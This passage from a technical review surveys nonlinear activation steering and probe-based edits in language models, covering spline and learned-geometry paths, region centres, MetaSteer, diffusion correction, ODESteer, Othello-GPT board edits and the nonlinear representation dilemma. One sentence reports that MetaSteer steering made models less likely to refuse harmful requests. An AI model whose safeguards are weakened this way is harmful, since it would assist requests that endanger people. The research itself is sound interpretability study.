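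The judge scored the strength of the tone, so a response can score 100 for sadness without answering the question. Raval and colleagues don't report separate scores for fluency or unrelated abilities.

### Clusters can look like curvature

To explain the gains, Raval and colleagues examined Llama's corrigibility activations. They clustered the examples without the trait and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors pointed in noticeably different directions from the overall vector. Small steps in kernel space also produced displacements in two main directions, whose lengths varied between activations.

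This is good evidence that a single vector is a compromise, but it doesn't show that there is a curve, since a few separate clusters on a flat surface would produce the same pattern. The evidence also comes from the only two-choice comparison that Curveball lost, so adapting to these differences didn't help it there.

A second measurement matches Curveball's wins and losses more closely. For each activation, the researchers compared the length of Curveball's displacement with the distance to the paired example from the other class. In Llama, the rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours where Curveball won, −0.42 for corrigibility, and close to zero for most tones. The researchers suggest using this correlation to decide which method to try. The rule is promising, but they found it in the same eight concepts it explains.

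### Learning a geometry from output distances

Oozeer and colleagues learn a curved geometry with an autoencoder instead of fitting a spline through ordered averages. Their encoder turns each activation into a short code with one number per possible answer. They train it so that the straight-line distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the corresponding prompts. They then compute the pullback metric from changes in this code instead of changes in the output.

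An optimiser starts from 50 points on a straight line between two activations and adjusts them to shorten the path under this metric. The method doesn't require labels for the training prompts or prior knowledge of whether the days form a loop.

The method still needs a list of answer tokens, such as the seven days, to compare outputs. The steering tests also use averages of labelled activations as endpoints. Oozeer and colleagues tested the method only on the four tasks with known values. To apply it to enthusiasm, a researcher would first have to decide which differences between outputs matter, and no short list of next tokens would cover them. Oozeer and colleagues leave the option of comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary for later.

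The next table compares the learned path with the straight line and the spline. Energy again measures distance from natural outputs, so lower is better. The straight line and the spline share an endpoint, so they have the same final probability.

| Task | Energy, learned path | Energy, better of the other two | Final probability of the intended answer, learned | Same, other two | Intermediate answers reached, learned | Same, spline |
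|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.0085 | 0.1011 | 20.2% | 4.9% | 63.1% | 36.9% |
| Months | 0.0456 | 0.1116 | 46.7% | 12.8% | 50.4% | 81.6% |
| Letters | 0.0352 | 0.0232 | 7.4% | 6.0% | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Ages | 0.5308 | 0.1882 | 78.5% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 95.4% |

The learned path ends with a higher probability of the intended answer in all four tasks. But its outputs are less natural for letters and ages, and it skips most of the values between distant ages. As with the exact pullback metric, nothing constrains the path to the ordered outputs.

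The successful encoder's better endpoint may come from how much of the activation it edits rather than from the geometry. Like the exact pullback path, it replaces the whole activation instead of only 64 principal components. Oozeer and colleagues also trained 22 encoders on those 64 components, and none of them steered the model. Their energies were within 0.001 of the straight line's, whether the training distances came from outputs or from activations, so learning a geometry added almost nothing when the edits were limited to the same components.

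They also checked the successful encoder against the exact output metric for weekdays. The two paths differed by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, and the encoder took about 30 seconds per pair instead of three minutes. But both optimisations start from the same straight line, so the paths would also be this close if neither had moved far from it. Measuring how far each path is from that line would show whether the two methods agree on a curve.

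### Many flat regions

If different parts of activation space need different edits, a collection of flat patches may be enough. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and ten directions of variation, the columns of Wₖ, so that an activation is approximately

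a ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

They fit the regions to 100 million activations without concept labels. They describe the result as capturing nonlinear manifolds, but each piece is a flat subspace, and a curved concept has to spread over several neighbouring pieces. Their steering doesn't follow a curve from piece to piece either. It moves straight towards one centre:

new a = (1 − α)a + αμₖ

The path is straight, but the displacement α(μₖ − a) depends on the starting activation a. The activation can't overshoot the centre μₖ because α is at most 1.

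Shafran and colleagues tried 15 steering strengths for each of 250 randomly chosen centres and had a judge score the text for the concept and for fluency. The median combined score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoder directions in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though results were weaker in Llama's layer 8. The centres also beat mean-difference vectors in most settings, but did worse than naming the concept in the prompt and worse than ReFT-r1, a method that trains a direction on labelled examples.

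The judge used a description of each method's own feature, so the centres and the autoencoder directions had different targets and the comparison isn't fully matched. Still, the gains show that an edit towards a location can improve on a fixed vector without following a curved path.

### Edits that depend on the context

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) steers without fitting a manifold. It adds small trainable matrices to the four weight matrices of each attention layer and trains them on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The trained weights stay fixed, but their effect on the activations varies with the prompt because attention also varies with the prompt. One set of weights per model then handles concepts that were not in the training data.

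On AxBench, which scores how well a response expresses a concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, the method beat prompting in all six models. The combined score, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose by 0.06 to 0.65. Fluency improved in every model, but the score for following the instruction fell in five of the six. Jafari and colleagues report mostly small changes on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which test general knowledge and truthfulness. In some contexts, the steering made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

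The gain over prompting could come entirely from training on preference data. The comparison should include a fixed vector trained on the same pairs to isolate the benefit of context-dependent edits. Jafari and colleagues measure the curvature of the path that activations take from one segment of a response to the next, which doesn't describe how the values of a concept are arranged.

### Moving a steered activation back towards natural ones

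Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, keep the ordinary steering vector and correct the activation afterwards. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on a billion activations from web text. It needs no concept labels and no assumption about the shape of the data. After adding the steering vector, they rescale the activation to z and mix it with random noise n:

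noisy z = 0.5z + 0.5n

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. The hope is that it discards whatever looks unnatural and keeps the intended concept.

This design has an unusually clean baseline, the same vector without the correction. Luo and colleagues also compared the trade-off between concept and fluency over many strengths, to check whether the correction merely weakens the edit. At equal fluency, the corrected activations expressed the concept more strongly, both for 500 sparse autoencoder directions in Llama 8B and for three personality traits. For an "evil" persona, a vector of strength 3 with the correction was as fluent as one of strength 2 without it. In a sentiment task, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

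In Llama 1B, sentiment steering improved as the diffusion model received more training compute, in step with how well the diffusion model had learned the distribution of activations.

These results are good evidence that staying close to natural activations improves fluency, but they don't show that those activations lie on a curved surface. If the activations formed a single flat cloud with a normal distribution, the best denoiser would be a linear map, which could still pull an extreme activation back. Repeating the test with a linear correction would show how much the diffusion model gains from learning a more complicated shape.

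### Recalculating the direction at every step

Steering can also follow a curved path if its direction changes along the way. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, treat steering as a differential equation, da/dt = v(a), in which the direction v depends on the current activation a. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) explains that adding a vector once, as in ordinary steering, is a single Euler step, which follows the initial direction for the whole distance. ODESteer takes several shorter steps and recalculates the direction each time.

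The direction comes from the log-density ratio

h(a) = ln(p₊(a)/p₋(a))

where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of activations with and without the desired behaviour. Suppose each step follows the steepest increase in h. If both groups have normal distributions with the same covariance, that direction is the same everywhere, so many short steps give the same result as one long one. The path bends only if the two distributions differ in a more complicated way, and this doesn't require either group to lie on a curve.

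A higher ratio also does not mean that an activation is more natural. Take two normal distributions on a line, with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The log ratio is h(a) = 2a, which rises without limit. At a = 10 the ratio overwhelmingly favours the first group, although that group almost never produces such a value.

*ODESteer* reports improvements over earlier steering methods of 5.7% on TruthfulQA, 2.5% on UltraFeedback (a test of response quality) and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. Differences in training data could also affect such comparisons, so *UniSteer* (2026), which uses ODESteer as a baseline, gives every method the same data.

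Adaptive steering can also use linear approximations. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates the model as a linear system whose matrices change as the computation proceeds, then uses that system to choose the edits. ODESteer is closer to steering with a classifier, because a classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from the two groups estimates the same log-density ratio that ODESteer uses.

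## Editing activations through nonlinear probes

Years before ODESteer, researchers edited activations by following a classifier's gradient, with the narrower aim of changing one property. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict that property from an activation. In one case, the property was which disc lies on one square of a game board. They then adjusted the activation until the probe predicted a different value, and ran the rest of the model from there. The method needs labels but no formula for a curve, so it can be used when a representation's shape is unknown, but the lack of a formula also makes its results harder to interpret.

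### Gradient descent on an activation

Training a probe means changing its weights to reduce a loss. For the edit, the researcher freezes the weights and changes the activation x instead:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), target)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, α is the step size, and L is usually the cross-entropy between the output and the target value. If the probe is linear and has only two possible outputs, the gradient always lies along the same line, and the edit amounts to adding a steering vector. The gradient of a nonlinear probe depends on x, so the researcher recalculates it after each step.

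For a probe that reads the angle θ on a weekday circle of radius 1, with the loss ½(θ − θ*)² for a target angle θ*, the gradient is tangent to the circle at every point. Monday and Thursday are 2.69 radians apart, so a single step toward Thursday with step size α = 1 moves Monday from (1, 0) to (1, 2.69), which is at 70 degrees and far outside the circle. With α = 0.01, several hundred steps follow the circle closely without a fitted spline and reach Thursday's 154.3 degrees at a radius of 1.02.

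This works so well because the imaginary probe responds only to the angle. But a trained probe learns to match the angle near its training activations, and its training doesn't constrain its gradient away from those activations or in directions along which they barely vary.

The researcher also has to decide when to stop, for example after a fixed number of steps or once the loss stops improving. To keep the edited activation x′ near the original, one can add a penalty on the distance moved, λ‖x′ − x‖², to the loss. For a linear probe w, a target t and the loss ½(wᵀx′ − t)² + ½λ‖x′ − x‖², the best edit is

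x′ = x + (t − wᵀx)w/(‖w‖² + λ)

With λ close to 0, this is the smallest change that reaches the target. A larger λ makes the edit fall short. Another drawback on a circle is that the penalty is the same for a long move to a real Thursday activation and an equally long move to a place where no activations lie.

### Two readings of one sentence

In an early use of the method, Tucker, Qian and Levy (*What if This Modified That?*, 2021) gave the language model BERT grammatically ambiguous sentences with a missing word, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling". The missing word should be "were" if the woman saw both of them, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

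Their probes predicted either each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree or the distance between two words in that tree. They edited the activations to make the probe's predictions match one of the two trees, and stopped when the loss had not improved for 5,000 updates. Waiting for only 50 updates gave similar results. They did not penalize distance from the original activations.

Editing activations with a three-layer distance probe made plural verbs more likely when the edit was towards the "were" tree than when it was towards the "was" tree, at every layer from 4 to 21. The linear distance probe worked less well, and the depth probe produced no consistent change. The model therefore seems to use something close to distances in the tree, although depth is just as easy to read from its activations.

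A second BERT model, fine-tuned to answer questions, behaved differently. Editing its activations changed the trees read from them as intended but barely changed its answers. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of tree.

### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known edits of this kind are to Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello. In the game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as "E3", not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

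To find out whether the model tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong in every layer. Two-layer probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. On a model with random weights, they got at least 25% wrong, so the probes weren't computing the board from the moves on their own.

The edit changes one square, so if the model uses the board state that the probe decodes, it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. The researchers applied the gradient edit at the last move's position, in the fourth layer and every later one. Editing a single layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers can still use unedited information. In one example, a probe on the layer after the first edit decoded the old colour again, and only repeated edits made the new colour last.

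The error score was the number of illegal moves among the model's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the average error was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. Since every illegal move in the list displaces a legal one, errors come in pairs, so an average of 0.12 means that the list was correct in at least 94% of cases.

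In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen these boards in training, so it can't be recalling which moves followed them. Later layers must be applying something like the rules of the game to the altered square and its neighbours.

Li and colleagues didn't penalise distance, but they did try penalising changes to the probe's reading of the other 63 squares. This gave no clear benefit. In that comparison, the error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight.

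### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear representation in the same model by changing the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white.

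| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The old labels, black and white, made the representation look nonlinear because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when the product m·s is 1 and white when it is −1. In (m, s) coordinates, black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line separates them. A two-layer probe can compute the product, but a linear probe can't, even though m itself is encoded along a direction.

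The product also suggests how a gradient edit could go wrong. Changing either s or m changes the colour that the probe reads, so the gradient has a component along the direction for whose turn it is. A large enough change to s would also reverse the colours read for all the other discs. The low error in the original experiment suggests that this rarely happened.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced the gradient edit with a fixed vector from the linear probe, which they added at each layer. They also tried erasing a disc, which the original study hadn't done.

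| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient of nonlinear probe | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The values are average errors, scored as before. The simpler edit works at least as well, so success with a nonlinear probe is not evidence that the model's own representation is nonlinear. The probe may only be converting between the researcher's variable and the model's. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that stores the square of a distance. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, depending on which quantity we consider natural.

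Relabelling doesn't always remove a curve, since the weekday circle stays a circle whatever we call the days.

The model doesn't rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. Near the end of a game, it often identifies them in an earlier layer than the one where the probe can read the full board. Editing the board representation still worked in the second half of games, reducing the error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model may combine several methods. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network, but it doesn't show that the models use it.

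### A memory stored by size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a nonlinearity that relabelling doesn't explain. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols and repeat them. In networks with 48 or 64 hidden units, swapping subspaces found by a variant of DAS never produced the right sequence. These networks seem to store every symbol in the same directions and mark its position by size. With sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence a, b, c becomes a + 0.1b + 0.01c. The network outputs the symbol with the largest term, subtracts that term, and moves on to the next. Any subspace that contains b's contribution also contains parts of the others, so a swap can't isolate it. To replace b with d, Csordás and colleagues instead added the difference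 between the two symbols, scaled by a learned function of position. In the example, they would add 0.1(d − b). This edit gave the right sequence 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% with 64. A control that couldn't learn how the scale decays scored 21% with 64 units. But the same edit scored 94% in networks with 1,024 units, where linear swaps scored 100%. A successful nonlinear edit is therefore weak evidence against a linear representation unless the linear edit fails. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers store anything this way.

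### Steering by the gradient of a classifier

More recent work uses the gradient to control the style of a model's text. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced K-Steering, which handles several attributes with one classifier. The classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units and gives a score to each of K attributes, such as six conversational tones or ten debating styles. The loss is

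L = −(mean score of wanted attributes) + (mean score of unwanted attributes)

The activation moves down the gradient of this loss, with steps that can shrink by a constant factor each time. A version for removing an attribute computes the gradient v of its score and reverses the activation's component along v:

new a = a − 2(a·v)v/‖v‖²

Unlike the edit that turns Monday into Thursday, this loss has no target value. The scores can keep rising however far the activation moves, so the loss doesn't determine how strong the edit should be. Oozeer and colleagues used binary search to find the largest strength at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the text coherent.

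In the main comparison, K-Steering took a single step, so the path was straight. Any advantage over a steering vector would have come from choosing a different direction for each activation. In three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, K-Steering beat averaged steering vectors and a second baseline in every setting but one, where it tied with the second baseline.

The researchers measured success with another classifier, which read the steered model's final layer. It had the same architecture and training procedure as the classifiers that supplied the gradients, but different training examples, so it may make the same errors. To check it, the researchers took the attribute combinations where its scores differed most between K-Steering and averaged vectors, and asked a language model which text showed the attributes more strongly. The language model's choice matched the classifier's in 10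 of 15 cases. Random guessing would match at least that often about 15% of the time, and agreement should have been easiest in these cases.

### Fooling the probe

A gradient edit is only guaranteed to change the probe's output. It could move the activation in directions that affect the probe but not the rest of the model. Image classifiers are known to change their predictions after alterations too small for people to see, and probes may be just as vulnerable to small edits.

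How much this matters depends on the result. In Othello-GPT, the output changed to the moves that the altered board allows, which would be very unlikely if the edit had only fooled the probe. The edit could still have acted through a dormant pathway, as a subspace swap can. In BERT's question answering, the output didn't change, either because the model doesn't use grammar for this task or because it uses grammar in a form that the edit missed. Tucker and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, partly because the same technique worked on the other BERT model, but they accept that their result can't prove it.

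A second probe, trained separately, can help show whether an edit changed the represented feature or only exploited a weakness of the first probe. If the second probe still reads the old value from the edited activation, the edit probably exploited such a weakness. If it reads the new value, the result is less conclusive, because networks trained on the same data often share weaknesses. Probing a later layer is a stricter check, since the new value has to persist through some of the model's own computation. The Othello edits show that it may not persist through even one layer.

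### Maps that can match any algorithm

A broader objection concerns nonlinear interventions in general. DAS rotates the activation before it swaps coordinates, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, requires a rotation. A researcher could use any invertible map φ, swap some coordinates of φ(h) between prompts, and return through φ⁻¹. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that with no limit on φ, the test becomes empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

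- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task can be matched perfectly to the network. By the second assumption, an activation identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. After each swap, the map finds the answer that the algorithm requires and returns an activation that produces it. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. For the months, one map would match Llama to an algorithm that rotates around a circle of twelve and another would match it to one that adds in base 10, both with an IIA of 100%, so the test that Feucht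 and colleagues used could not tell the two algorithms apart.

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps reproduced the drop in the third layer that Geiger and colleagues had found, but nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer. Nonlinear maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, compared with 50% for guessing. But no map matched the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

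The researchers also tested Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the model can do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests a linear representation but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

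However, IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. The maps had generalised to new sentences but not to new names, which is another reason to hold out whole values and not just prompts.

This objection applies less to gradient edits through a probe than it may appear to. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network give the predicted answers, whereas the Othello probes were trained only to read the board, not to produce particular moves after an edit. The probes also failed on a network with random weights, where the maps succeeded.

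### What fitting to natural activations rules out

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that researchers should intervene on the intrinsic coordinates of manifolds fitted to natural activations. They argue that this constraint "helps rule out degenerate solutions". Raval and colleagues similarly require that the map used for nonlinear steering capture the training activations with small residuals and be roughly invertible.

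The reply is a good answer to the results on random networks. A spline could also be fitted through the average activations of an untrained model, but steering along it would only produce the sort of output that the model gives anyway. The fit doesn't use the outputs, so it can't train the network to do the task.

Editing activations along a curve is less successful against the claim that several algorithms can match one trained network. Even if every edited activation is natural, a lookup table could in principle return, for each swap, the activation of an unrelated prompt that has the required answer. The curve's smoothness and small number of adjustable parameters do more to exclude such tables. But the researcher chooses both, so the data alone don't determine the coordinate. For example, a smooth closed curve can pass through the average activations for the seven days of the week in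 any order.

Even finding the right curve doesn't establish which algorithm the model uses. Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but adds them in base 10. Feucht and colleagues showed this by swapping results between questions about months and plain sums.

Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Csordás and colleagues' study of recurrent networks suggests a more practical approach. They allowed one specific form of nonlinear edit, derived from how the network's gates closed as it read the sequence, and showed that the edit failed when they held the key part constant. A curve fitted to activations can meet the same standard if the researcher states its form in advance and tests it against curves that pass through the same points in a different order.
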